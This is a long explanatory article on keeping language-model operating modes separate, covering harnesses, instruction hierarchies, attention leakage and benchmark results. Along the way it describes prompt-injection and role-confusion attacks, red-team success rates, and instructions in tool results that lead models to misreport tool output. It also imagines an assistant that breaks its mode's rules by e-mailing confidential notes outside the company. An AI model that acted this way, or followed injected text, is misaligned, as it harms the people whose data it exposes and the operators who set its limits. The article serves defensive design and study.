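# Enforcing operating modes in language model deployments: instructions in one conversation or separate conversations

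## What is an operating mode, and how can a deployment enforce one?

An operating mode is a state of a deployed language model with its own rules on what information the model may use and what actions it may take. Many products run the same model in several modes. For example, a programming assistant might plan a change in one mode and carry it out in another, and an office assistant might handle confidential papers in one mode and public papers in another. A product can enforce these rules with instructions in the conversation, with ordinary software around the model, or by giving each mode its own conversation.

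Suppose a small company runs one assistant for personnel cases and public announcements. In personnel mode, the assistant reads complaints, sick notes and salary records and helps write up cases, but it may not send anything outside the company. In announcements mode, it drafts press releases from material the company is willing to publish, and it may post drafts to the company's website. One manager does both jobs. In the morning she works on a complaint against the head of sales, who has agreed to leave. In the afternoon she needs a press release about the new head of sales.

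### How text reaches the model

A model cannot open a file or recall yesterday's conversation on its own. It relies on a harness, the ordinary software around it that assembles its context, runs its tools and stores its history. In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined twelve widely used harnesses and found that they drew on the user's messages, configuration files, notes from earlier sessions, lists of folders and recent entries in a project's change log.

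Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, assembles the model's input. The harness starts with the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions from whoever runs the product, and a description of every tool the model may call. It then adds notes on which folders the model may write to, any standing preferences of the user, the name of the current folder and, at the end, the user's request. Software converts all this text into one sequence of tokens, numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of one, and the model continues the sequence. If the model requests a tool, such as a command to print a file, the harness runs it, appends the output and sends the longer sequence back. This can happen hundreds of times before the model writes a message to the user.

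Documents reach the model the same way, inside a message or as the output of a tool. In the invented company, the complaint, the rule that it is confidential and the manager's request for a press release all become parts of a single sequence.

The model keeps nothing between calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers who build on Claude to send the full conversation history with every request. Developers can write the earlier replies themselves, and Claude will continue from there. OpenAI's developer documentation likewise describes each request as independent and stateless. Both companies can now store the history for the developer, though Anthropic's version is a trial feature, and the stored history expires five minutes after the last request. With storage, developers have less text to resend, but the earlier text still counts as input to the model, and OpenAI bills for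 it as input.

A harness has to put the model into personnel mode again at every call, through what it sends, because the model does not stay in that mode between calls.

A model's context window is all the text it can read when it produces its next word. The term also refers to the upper limit on that text, which includes the model's own output. When a conversation exceeds the limit, the harness must cut something or use compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter version, usually a summary. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ChatGPT cuts over-long conversations in a way that prioritises the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not know which parts the model can still see.

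The harness labels every message in the sequence with a role. OpenAI uses five roles: system for its own messages, developer for the customer who built the application, user for the person typing, assistant for the model's earlier replies, and tool for the results of tool calls. Model makers train their models to rank instructions by these labels in an instruction hierarchy, where system instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank text in tool results. In the 2025 *Model Spec*, tool results and quoted documents have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some. OpenAI replaced that edition in October 2026 with the one it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new edition still ranks instructions in an updated chain of command, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

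Following the ranking is a tendency that models learn in training, and OpenAI conceded in the 2025 edition that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document. By contrast, a file system that denies access to a folder does so regardless of how the user words the request.

### Rules on information and rules on action

The rules of a mode come in two kinds, and they differ in how well software can get hold of them.

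A rule on action limits what the model may do, such as sending an e-mail, changing a file or posting to a website. Instead of acting directly, the model writes a request in a fixed format, and the harness reads it before anything happens. This gives the company a single point at which to block the action. Blocking matters most here because nobody can reliably recall an e-mail once the harness has sent it.

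A rule on information limits what the model may use or disclose, and here the deployment has no single point at which to enforce it, because any word of the press release could reflect the complaint. The company could search each draft for the complainant's name, but the search would probably miss a draft that dwells on the successor's integrity because the model has read about the predecessor's lack of it. The model may also be allowed to use information that it must not disclose. In personnel mode, for example, it might properly consider an employee's salary when it suggests a settlement, but the letter to the employee's line manager must leave the figure out.

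Most real modes combine rules on action with rules on information. Announcements mode, for example, needs a rule on action ("post drafts, but only to the website") and a rule on information ("draft only from publishable material").

### Study mode, a mode made of instructions

ChatGPT's study mode consists largely of written instructions to the model. When a student turns it on, ChatGPT gives questions, hints and explanations in stages instead of a finished answer. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) attributes this behaviour to custom system instructions written with teachers and specialists in pedagogy. In the blog post *OpenAI* (2025), Willison tried several ways of making ChatGPT repeat those instructions, got the same text each time and concluded that it was probably the real prompt. OpenAI accepted "some inconsistent behavior" in exchange for a method it could revise quickly, and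 planned to train the behaviour into its models later. In March 2026, OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* still attributed study mode to custom system instructions.

The student can turn study mode on or off during an ordinary conversation. OpenAI's current help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, warns that the mode may sometimes give a direct answer and suggests that the student ask for hints instead.

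When study mode launched, parents had no way to keep a student in it, according to BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating*. Administrators of some university and school workspaces can now require study mode, which removes the selector. A parent with a linked account can also set hours during which new conversations start in study mode, though conversations already under way are exempt. These controls determine whether the instructions are present in a conversation, but they don't guarantee that the model follows them.

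Instructions may be good enough for a tutor. In a randomized trial that OpenAI ran with over 300 college students, those offered study mode scored about 15% higher on a microeconomics exam than students with ordinary web resources, but not distinguishably higher on a neuroscience exam. The comparison group had no AI, so the trial doesn't show how much the instructions add to plain ChatGPT. An occasional lapse does little harm, since it only means that a student sees an answer too early. A separate conversation wouldn't help much either, because the model can work out the answer for itself. It could help more with the complaint against the head of sales, which is available to the model only because the harness put it into the context window.

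### The means of enforcement, from weakest to strongest

The weakest way to enforce a mode is a plain mode instruction, text in the context window that states the current mode and what it allows. For example, the manager, or the harness on her behalf, writes "we are now in announcements mode; do not use the personnel files". Enforcement then depends on how the model weighs that sentence against the rest of the text in the context window.

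A harness can place the same sentence in a system message partway through the conversation. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* covers this technique and lists mode switches among its uses. From that point on, the new instruction takes precedence over the user's messages and earlier system messages. For a mode that grants standing permissions, Anthropic suggests a short reminder every several turns and a notice when the mode ends. It also cautions developers to keep documents and web pages out of system messages, since anything placed there gains the operator's authority. It advises them to state facts ("announcements mode is on") rather than tell the model to ignore the user, because Claude's training makes it resist system text that appears to work against the user.

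A permission check is code in the harness that allows or refuses a tool call independently of the model. Coding tools can use one to enforce a plan mode, in which the model may read files but not change them. Codex combines the check with an instruction. Its harness confines shell commands to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and describes the restrictions to the model in a developer message. Bolin explains that when the user changes the settings, the harness appends a new message in the same format. The sandbox covers only the command tool that comes with Codex, so tools from other suppliers have to provide their own safeguards. A company that relies on permission checks therefore needs one for every tool that can do harm.

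A separate conversation keeps the other mode's material out of the context window. Since the model retains nothing between calls, the harness only has to start a second sequence that leaves out the first. The model then writes the press release without the complaint in its context. Many agents already do something similar when they hand a task to a sub-agent, which Li and colleagues describe as starting with a fresh context and its own system prompt.

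That holds only if nothing else brings the complaint back. Persistent memory, the information that a product keeps about a user and adds to later conversations, can do so. Li and colleagues found that popular agents automatically load memory files into every new session, and ChatGPT's study mode can draw on saved memories and past chats. Separate memory prevents this by giving each mode its own store of persistent memory, or by giving a mode none.

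The strongest way to enforce a mode is to give it a separate model or account. If announcements mode uses an account without access to the personnel system, even a faulty harness cannot fetch the complaint. A separate model matters when a company has trained a model on its confidential records, because starting a new conversation does not remove what the model learned in training.

The order is only a rough guide because the methods prevent different problems. A permission check can stop the model from sending an e-mail, but it does not remove a salary figure that is already in the context window. A separate conversation keeps the figure out, but does not by itself stop announcements mode from posting a draft in the wrong place.

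### Three ways a mode fails

Operating modes can fail even without an attacker who hides commands in a web page, which is where discussions of security usually start. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys research and vendors' guides for the ways prompts go wrong, and only a few of its entries involve hostile input. The others include conflicting instructions, roles that the developer failed to separate, irrelevant material that distracts the model, and directives that fade in a long session, as when a programmer asks for one testing tool at the start and later gets tests written for another. The taxonomy classifies failures but does not measure how often each kind occurs. Three kinds matter for modes, and each has a counterpart in how OpenAI meant ChatGPT to work.

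Loss occurs when a mode instruction stops working because it has weakened as the conversation grew longer or has dropped out of the context. After a long morning on the case, the harness shortens the history and removes the rule against sending anything outside the company, and the assistant then e-mails its notes to an outside recruiter. ChatGPT routinely cuts long conversations, which can have the same effect on any instruction that the scheme does not keep.

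In an override, later text in the conversation leads the model to break the rules of its mode. For example, the manager, in a hurry, asks for a fuller account of why the head of sales is leaving, and the assistant uses the complaint to write one. Under the 2025 *Model Spec*, a later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank, so if the mode instruction was an ordinary user message, a model that drops it is doing what OpenAI intended.

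Leakage is material from one mode affecting what the model produces in another. In the manager's case, nobody mentions the complaint in the afternoon, but the press release thanks the head of sales in oddly cool terms and promises the sales team a fresh start. OpenAI asked its models to lean towards treating earlier context as still relevant when they cannot tell whether a user has changed the subject. The October 2026 edition of its guidance has a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want, Newsroom America reports. Using earlier context is convenient for most users because they do not have to repeat themselves, but the manager needs the model to disregard the complaint from midday. A mode instruction can tell the model to do this but cannot remove the complaint from the context window.

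## Why does text from one mode still affect the model in another?

When the manager asks for her press release, her request is in the same sequence as the complaint and the rule against using it. To produce each word, the model runs a calculation called attention, which draws on all the earlier tokens in that sequence. The rule is written in words, so it adds tokens to this calculation without removing the complaint's.

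### How attention combines the text

Nearly all deployed language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and revises that list in a series of layers, often several dozen. Attention is the step in each layer that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Suppose the model has written "We thank our outgoing head of sales for" and needs the next word. At the last position, "for", the calculation runs as follows:

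1. The model computes a query from the numbers at that position. The query is a shorter list that encodes what kind of information would help there.
2. Every token so far, including those of the complaint, has a key and a value, two further lists that the model computed when it read the token. The key encodes what kind of information the token offers, and the value is the information itself.
3. The model multiplies the query and each key number by number and adds up the products. It divides the sum by the square root of the key's length, which keeps it in a workable range. The result is the token's score.
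4. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that the weights add up to 1.
5. The model multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results and uses the sum to update the numbers at "for".

Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at "for" into a probability for every possible next token.

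A model encodes each token using only that token and the text before it. If the complaint comes before the rule, the model encodes it as ordinary working material, and the rule cannot revise that encoding. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, traced a case of this in grammar. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", a reader first takes the deer to be what the man hunted and then has to give that reading up. After such a sentence, language models still leaned towards the abandoned structure in the next one, about three quarters as strongly as after a sentence where the deer was the object. The later words had corrected the reading without changing the stored numbers for "the deer", and replacing those numbers removed almost all of the effect in the two largest models in this test.

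### The softmax argument and its limits

In *When the Loop Closes* (April 2026), Cheng and Song conclude from step 4 that an instruction cannot guarantee isolation, however carefully someone words it. Because e raised to any finite power is greater than zero, every token that the model can read gets a positive weight. An instruction to ignore the complaint adds tokens that compete with the complaint for weight, and it may change the queries at later positions, but it cannot reduce the complaint's weight to zero.

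The paper makes an exception for keys at an exact right angle to the query, which produce a score of zero. This exception is unnecessary because e to the power of zero is 1, so such a token gets more weight than any token with a negative score. However, computers store numbers with limited precision, so a small enough weight can round to zero.

A bigger difficulty is that the argument applies to every irrelevant token in every context. When a model answers a question from page 9 of a manual, the text on page 212 also has a positive weight, yet the answer is usually right, so we need to know how small the weight can get, not only that it is positive.

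Suppose the morning has left 10,000 tokens of off-limits text in the context window, next to 2,000 other tokens: the mode instruction, the request and the publishable material. To keep the sum simple, let all the off-limits tokens have the same score and all the others a score that is higher by d. The common part of the scores cancels out, and the off-limits text receives this share of the attention:

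10,000 / (10,000 + 2,000 × e^d)

| Score gap d | Share of attention on off-limits text |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 5 | 3.3% |
| 10 | 0.02% |
| 15 | 0.00015% |

With no gap, the complaint dominates because of its length. With a gap of 10, its share is close to zero, and the formula allows a well-trained model to produce a gap that large. The share never reaches zero, as Cheng and Song argue, but it can be too small to change a single word of the output.

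Real scores vary, though, so a single token can receive much more attention than the average suggests. If d = 10 and one off-limits token scores 5 points higher than the permitted ones, perhaps because it names the post that the press release is about, that token alone receives about 7% of the attention. Modes that deal with the same people and events, as the manager's modes do with the head of sales, are therefore harder to keep separate than modes with nothing in common.

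The share of attention is also a poor measure of influence. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, questions with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. Among the hardest questions, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model broke the rule and 1.2% when it kept it, so the attention weights could not have been used to pick out the failures. The two groups diverged only in the last six of the model's 28 layers. Much of the difference there came from the feed-forward networks, the parts of a layer that process one position at a time and don't read other tokens.

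The softmax argument shows that isolation between modes is not guaranteed, but not that text from one mode affects another enough to matter in practice. Cheng and Song concede that trained models follow instructions far more reliably than chance. Their evidence from use is one person's experience with two versions of an assistant. They expect isolation to get less reliable as the context fills up, the user switches modes more often and the history grows.

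### Hiding text with a mask

The software that runs a model can stop it from attending to chosen tokens, which an instruction cannot do. It uses an attention mask, which sets the scores for those tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights become exactly zero. Every model of this kind already uses a mask to hide later tokens from earlier ones. The software could also hide earlier tokens from later ones, as researchers who study models routinely do. Cheng and Song consider only the mask that hides later tokens, and rightly say that it can't hide a complaint that came first.

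How much this achieves depends on when the mask starts. If it hides the complaint from every token that follows, the effect is much the same as leaving the complaint out. But if the mask starts at midday, the model has already written the morning's replies with the complaint in view. Those replies may repeat parts of it. Even if they don't, their keys and values still carry information from it, because the model computed them while it could read the complaint.

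Ding tested this by having models read "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." and then continue "To confirm, the meeting is on". In the control, the first statement was about a dinner on Thursday, so the word appeared equally often. In eight of nine models, the old value still influenced the answer, making the odds of "Thursday" against "Monday" roughly 2 to 10 times higher than in the control. Ding then masked the old statement in two ways. Hiding it only from the position that produces the answer left the effect intact in six of the models. Hiding it from all later positions removed the effect, because the text in between, including the correction itself, had been passing the old value along. In the other three models, hiding it from the answer position alone halved the effect or removed it.

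*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) reports something similar for stray material, such as a sentence about computers ahead of a question about Germany. Even if the model avoids the unrelated text when it answers, what that text contributed earlier remains. To undo the complaint's effect at midday, the harness would have to drop the morning's replies along with the complaint, or have the model rewrite them without it, so it might as well start a new conversation.

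### Labels that the model does not fully register

A mode instruction in a system message has one advantage over the complaint, its higher rank in the instruction hierarchy. That rank helps only to the extent that the model keeps track of which text carries which label.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built a tool called a role probe to check this. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in the markers for each of five roles in turn: system, user, reasoning (the text a model writes for itself before it answers), assistant and tool. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal numbers. Because the passages were the same for every role, the classifier could learn only how the markers affect those numbers, and not how the roles usually differ in content or style, such as that users tend to ask questions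 or that reasoning tends to ramble.

The researchers applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct markers in place, the probe assigned the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. That average was 83% when they removed all the markers and 85% when they wrapped the entire conversation in user markers. In the last case, the probe assigned the same text a 2% probability of coming from the user. The classification depended on how the text was written and hardly at all on the markers.

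That result comes from one conversation in one model, but a larger test found a similar result. In 200 real conversations and four open models, text written by users still registered as user text at 76–88% after the researchers marked it as tool output. Attackers can exploit this role confusion by writing text that imitates a more trusted role, and these attacks succeed more often when the probes detect more confusion.

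Operating modes can have this problem even without an attacker. The personnel file might contain an e-mail from a director: "Please make sure the sales team hears that this behaviour had consequences." The harness delivers the e-mail as a tool result, which has no authority, but the e-mail reads like a request from the user. It is still in the context window in the afternoon, and it concerns the same team as the press release.

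Ye and colleagues also found that the later text appears in the sequence, the less it registers as system text, and that adding system markers makes no difference. This counts against having a harness announce a change of mode in a system message halfway through a conversation. However, the probes need access to a model's internals, so the finding covers open models and may not hold for Claude, the model for which Anthropic recommends the technique.

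### What happens inside the model when instructions conflict

Labels do affect behaviour in some models. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 pairs of instructions that no reply can satisfy together, such as answering in JSON (a data format) and answering in plain prose. One instruction went in the system message and the other in the user's message, while in a control both went in the user's message. Compared with the control, putting an instruction in the system message raised compliance with it by 45 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B but lowered it by 29 points in Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system message in only a tenth of the conflicts.

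Llama seems to detect the conflict before it writes anything. The researchers trained classifiers on its internal activations at the last token of the prompt, and the best one predicted which instruction would win with 97% accuracy. Part of that accuracy is easy to achieve because some instructions nearly always lose. A classifier given only which instructions were used, how they were phrased and how they were arranged reached 80%. The other 17 points come from information in the activations beyond those facts. Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b produced similar results.

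The researchers then tried to make the model favour the system message. They trained a classifier on each of four conflicts and averaged the four directions that separated "system wins" from "user wins". They added a multiple of this average to the model's activations at layer 12 while it wrote. The share of usable replies that followed the system message rose from 0.132 to 0.530. The direction that separated the two outcomes most cleanly raised it only to 0.156 and also caused refusals and repetition.

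When a user's instruction overrides the system's, Llama still has the system's instruction in its context, and its internals contain a readable sign of which instruction it will follow. Someone with access to those internals could in principle flag the override before the first word appears. Steering is far from ready to enforce a mode. Nearly half of the steered replies still broke the system's rule, two of the eight arrangements did not respond, and the evidence covers only one small model and four conflicts about format and wording. Whether confidentiality rules behave the same way is an open question.

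### Experiments that tell a model to disregard something

Leakage can occur even when instructions don't conflict, because a model gives a higher probability to words it has just read, whether or not they are relevant. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) calls this contextual entrainment. If "Bananas are yellow" precedes "Greece is located in", the word "yellow" becomes a more likely continuation, though still a poor one. Even a single random word has this effect. For modes, the question is how much of this effect remains when someone tells the model to ignore the earlier text.

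The clearest test is to remove the material and see what changes. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) defines influence this way. Its procedure is to sample an answer with everything present, withhold one piece of information, sample several more answers and compare them with the first. The manager could run the same test by withholding the complaint, although comparing final answers would miss a change of tone. Asking the model whether it used the complaint is less reliable. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) examines words whose removal changes a model's output even though the model predicts that it would not.

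In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note claiming that the text was a revision and had earlier received a certain score. The researchers had drawn that score at random from the range below the pass mark of 4. The note lowered grades in seven of the eight models, by between 0.03 points (Llama-3.3-70B) and 0.71 points (Claude 4.5 Sonnet).

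The researchers then added a warning that notes about earlier scores "MUST NOT influence your judgment" and tested it on GPT-4.1 with one of the texts. The note lowered the grade by 0.429 points without the warning and by 0.457 with it. The warning did stop GPT-4.1 from giving lower grades when the earlier score was lower, but the model still marked the text down because the note was there.

The warning worked much better on a second task, in which GPT-4.1 sorted 219 cases from a company's compliance checks, with or without a wrong label from a supposed earlier decision. Without the warning, the wrong label cut accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, accuracy was 74% whether or not the label was present. The model still switched to the wrong label in 7 of the 163 cases it had got right without the label, compared with 17 of 167 when there was no warning. Kapetanovic and colleagues decline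 to recommend any wording for general use and advise leaving out the irrelevant notes where the workflow allows it.

Both tasks have a fixed scale or a short list of answers, whereas a press release is free text. The closest experiment to that case is in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment", with or without the addition "Do not mention white bear". The forbidden term appeared in 10% of replies without the prohibition and in none with it. But replies with the prohibition were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden term than replies without it. When told not to mention self-harm, for example, the models often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

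The shift was small, at 0.012 on a similarity scale. The concept was easier to detect inside the model, where detection was strongest when the prompt asked for the concept, weaker when the prompt forbade it, and weakest when the prompt didn't mention it. The authors point out that detecting a concept does not prove that it caused the change in the replies. The experiment probably understates the problem for the manager, because the white bear appeared only in the prohibition, whereas her context window holds the whole complaint.

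Models do sometimes ignore misleading material. In its review of related work, *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites graders that often ignore a wrong model answer, but also code auditors that miss flaws after false assurances, a problem that instructions do not reliably fix. It concludes that the effect depends on the task and on the form the material takes. A developer can't assume that a reassuring result in one mode will hold in another without testing it there. Much of this evidence comes from small open models, and the test of the warning comes from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. Newer models may well do better, but the experiments would need to be repeated on them.

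### Do longer rules make it worse?

Cheng and Song predict that a longer, more detailed isolation rule will increase leakage, because spelling out what the model must not use also points the model to that material. They call this the elaboration paradox and have not tested it. If they are right, it would change how developers write mode instructions.

Experiments with forbidden words give it some support. In Rana's study, the model used the forbidden word in 5% of replies when the word was unlikely to begin with, and in 44% when it was the natural answer. The instruction made the word more likely than it would have been with no instruction in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes. Naming a forbidden word can therefore make it more likely, but usually doesn't. In most failures, the instruction lowered the word's probability too little or hardly changed it.

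*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports a rebound in most of nine open models, with gpt-oss-20b as an exception. The word X was more probable immediately after "do not mention X" than after a long stretch of other text. This comparison doesn't show whether the prohibition or the recent mention of X caused the effect. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that forbidding a concept left a weaker trace than asking for it, which suggests that much of the effect comes from the mention.

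The prediction is about what happens when a rule gets longer and the off-limits material stays the same, but none of these studies tested that. A longer rule could just as well help, by making it clearer which text is off limits and so widening the gap in scores. An easy test would be to keep the complaint fixed, write rules of 50, 500 and 5,000 tokens, some with details of the case and some without, and compare the resulting press releases with those written when the complaint is absent.

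Until somebody tests this, it is sensible to write a rule that describes what the model may use ("draft only from the press folder") and leaves out the details of the complaint. Rana makes a similar suggestion for forbidden words, also untested. Apart from the paradox, leaving the details out also keeps the harness from copying the complaint into a fresh conversation along with the rule.

### What leaving the text out guarantees

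A model's output depends on its trained weights, the tokens in its context window and the random draws the software uses to pick each token. Suppose two mornings at the company differ only in what the complaint alleges. If the harness starts the afternoon in a new conversation with nothing from the morning in it, the model receives the same tokens on both days, so any given press release is equally likely on either day.

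This holds for weak and strong models alike, whatever the scores, labels or wording of the rules. It is also easy to check, because a developer can read the log of what the harness sent to see whether the complaint was in the context window. Checking whether a model obeys an instruction is harder, because the developer has to run the model many times and can only estimate how often it fails.

The guarantee covers only the text of the complaint, and the same information can reach the model through other text. A summary of the morning's work would bring some of it back, as persistent memory would. The manager can also reveal some of it herself by typing "keep the thanks short, given how things ended". Even without a hint, the model might guess that a sudden departure had an unhappy cause and write a cool farewell. That would be a bad press release, but the model would have been just as likely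 to write it if nobody had complained.

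## How often do models keep to a mode when later text contradicts it?

A company that keeps both modes in one conversation relies on the model to follow the mode instruction over any later text that contradicts it. In announcements mode, for example, the manager might ask for the real reason the head of sales is leaving, or a web page the assistant reads might contain an instruction to post something. In a 2026 comparison, the best model followed the higher-ranking instruction in such conflicts about 98% of the time, and the worst did so about a third of the time.

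### How models learn the ranking

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the ranking in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) because models often gave a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from strangers. They divided lower-ranking instructions into those that fit the higher-ranking ones and those that don't. For example, if the system prompt sets up a car-sales assistant, the model should reply in Spanish when a user asks it to. If a user tells it to sell a car for a dollar, it should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it can't otherwise continue.

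For instructions that fit, the researchers split requests such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For instructions that don't fit, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen them. This training imitates the effect of using a separate conversation, where the text is actually left out.

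GPT-3.5 Turbo became more robust on all the main safety tests, by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack held out of the training data. It also refused more harmless requests on two tests where the researchers had designed the requests to resemble attacks. Describing the ranking in the system message, without the training, helped much less.

The original scheme had three main ranks, and OpenAI later added one for developers. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) presents a method for five and notes that no published method had gone beyond three or four. A product can easily have more than four sources of instructions, such as company policy, the current mode, a project's settings, the user and the documents. If two of them share a rank, the ranking can't settle a conflict between them.

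### IH-Challenge

This behaviour is hard to train. A model may fail because the task is difficult, not because it misjudged which instruction ranks higher. A second model that grades the replies may misjudge a subtle conflict. The model being trained may also learn a shortcut, such as refusing whenever someone mentions a password. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), also from OpenAI, designed the training tasks in *IH-Challenge* to avoid these problems.

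They define the ranking as a rule for narrowing down the acceptable replies. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let C₁, C₂ and so on be the sets that each role's instructions allow, in the order system, developer, user, tool. Then, for each role in turn:

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one reply is in both sets
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if there is none

Suppose the developer message forbids mentioning personnel cases. If the manager asks for a 200-word press release, her request further narrows the set of acceptable replies. If she asks for one that describes the complaint, no reply satisfies both instructions, so the set stays as the developer left it. Taken literally, the formula would also discard her 200-word limit if it came in the same message, so in practice the model has to separate the parts of her request that conflict with the developer message from those that don't.

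The formula suits rules about what a reply contains, but not a rule such as "draft only from publishable material". The same sentence may be acceptable if the model took it from the press folder but not if it came from the complaint, and no test of the finished text can distinguish the two cases.

Guo and colleagues tested only rules that a short program can check. In one task, a higher-ranking message bans a word, a lower-ranking message tries to get the model to use it, and the program searches the reply for the word. The program checks the reply only against the higher-ranking instruction, so its result is valid whatever the lower-ranking message contains. Other tasks require valid JSON, forbid the model to reveal a PIN, or combine up to six rules. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password labeled not confidential in the higher-ranking message.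 A refusal counts as a failure in these tasks.

During training, a second model without safety training writes the conflicting messages. It tries a message on the current version of the model being trained, sees whether the reply passes the program's check, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of tries. The model being trained then answers the final message several times, and reinforcement learning strengthens the behaviour that passes. As that model improves, the second model has to find harder messages.

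After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. In conversations with several turns where the user contradicted the developer, the case closest to the manager's, its score rose from 83% to 95%. Its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%. On instructions hidden in third-party content, its score rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal test, but only from 88% to 91% on a public test. The trained model did slightly worse as a general assistant. Its answers beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%.

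Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and refine their attempts. These attackers got the original model to break the rule in 36.2% of tasks and the trained model in 11.7%. Only 0.4% of attempts against the trained model succeeded, but the attackers made an average of 52 attempts per task. When the same model also checked each reply and blocked any that it judged to break the ranking, the attackers succeeded in 7.1% of tasks.

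A developer might also repeat the mode instruction after the text that could contradict it. This made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. In the trained model, this and similar additions either increased robustness a little with a larger loss of capability, or reduced both.

### Marking instructions inside the network

Models trained in this way still have to infer each token's rank from the markers around a message, and the tests with role probes showed that several open models rely largely on writing style. Some researchers have therefore changed how the network represents its input. Guo and colleagues describe instructional segment embedding, in which the model learns a separate set of numbers for each role and adds it to the numbers representing each token in that role. Every token of a tool result is then marked as part of a tool result, even if it sounds like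 the user. A related design, ASIDE, rotates the numbers for data tokens, so that a word in a document starts with a different representation from the same word in an instruction.

Both designs give later layers a clearer signal of each text's role. That could help against overrides, where the model treats a document's words as an order. Neither hides the text, though, so leakage would remain possible.

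### Which rules hold best

McCauley, Kan and Martin, of the security company HiddenLayer, compared models on a wider range of rules in *IH-BENCHMARK* (2026). They tested 32 configurations, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, and ran each one five times on 2,323 scenarios with conflicting instructions. In some scenarios the user contradicts the system message, and in the rest an instruction in a tool result interferes with the user's request.

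Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% for Qwen 3 235B-A22B to 97.8% for GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort. The average was 84.6% when the user contradicted the system message and 69.6% when a tool result contradicted the user. In comparable scenarios without a conflict, the models passed 96.6% and 98.3% of the time, respectively, so most of the failures come from the conflict, not the difficulty of the tasks. Grok 4.20 with reasoning complied 92.7% of the time when the contradiction came from the user but only 61.2% when it came from a tool result, so a company that tests only what its own staff might type could badly overestimate a model's compliance.

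The averages differ widely between kinds of rule:

| Rule | User contradicts system | Tool result contradicts user |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to permitted topics and attitudes | 93.8% | not tested |
| Use a tool only on permitted targets or with permitted settings | 91.5% | 76.7% |
| Keep to the required format, wording or language | 84.5% | 49.8% |
| Report information accurately and completely | 84.5% | 66.7% |
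| Do not disclose protected information | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| Take only permitted actions with tools | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| Keep to the user's task | not tested | 66.6% |

The low average for actions comes mostly from broad bans. When the system message banned a single named tool, models complied 89.5% of the time. When it banned every tool except one, they complied 70.4% of the time, and when it banned all tools, 53.2%. Modes for planning or confidential work often need a broad ban. McCauley and colleagues don't explain the result. One possible reason is that models are trained extensively to use tools on request, and here the model is given a list of tools and the user asks for one of them. A permission check can enforce this kind of ban even when the model doesn't comply.

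The strongest models did much better. GPT-5.4 at medium effort averaged 98.3% when users contradicted the system message, and it followed every rule about tools. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every conflicting instruction in a tool result, but when users contradicted the system message, it followed only 81.6% of the rules about which tools to use. The later Opus 4.7 followed 99.7% of them.

GPT-5.4's weakest result against users was on disclosure, at 95.5%. That category is the closest to the manager's problem, but it covers only blunt breaches, either revealing sensitive customer data in the context or copying out a tool's raw output. A press release with a cool tone would not count as a breach. Models also did slightly worse when the user asked for something that would break the rule without openly challenging it (83.1%) than when the user challenged it openly (85.8%). The manager is more likely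 to ask in the first way, because she wants a fuller press release and isn't trying to defeat the assistant's instructions.

Instructions in tool results changed models' answers more often than their actions. Models resisted 94% of instructions to close other customers' support tickets, but only 45.4% of instructions to misreport what a tool had returned. If that pattern carries over, the director's e-mail in the personnel file is more likely to affect what the assistant writes in its answer than to make it send a message.

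### Does firmer wording help?

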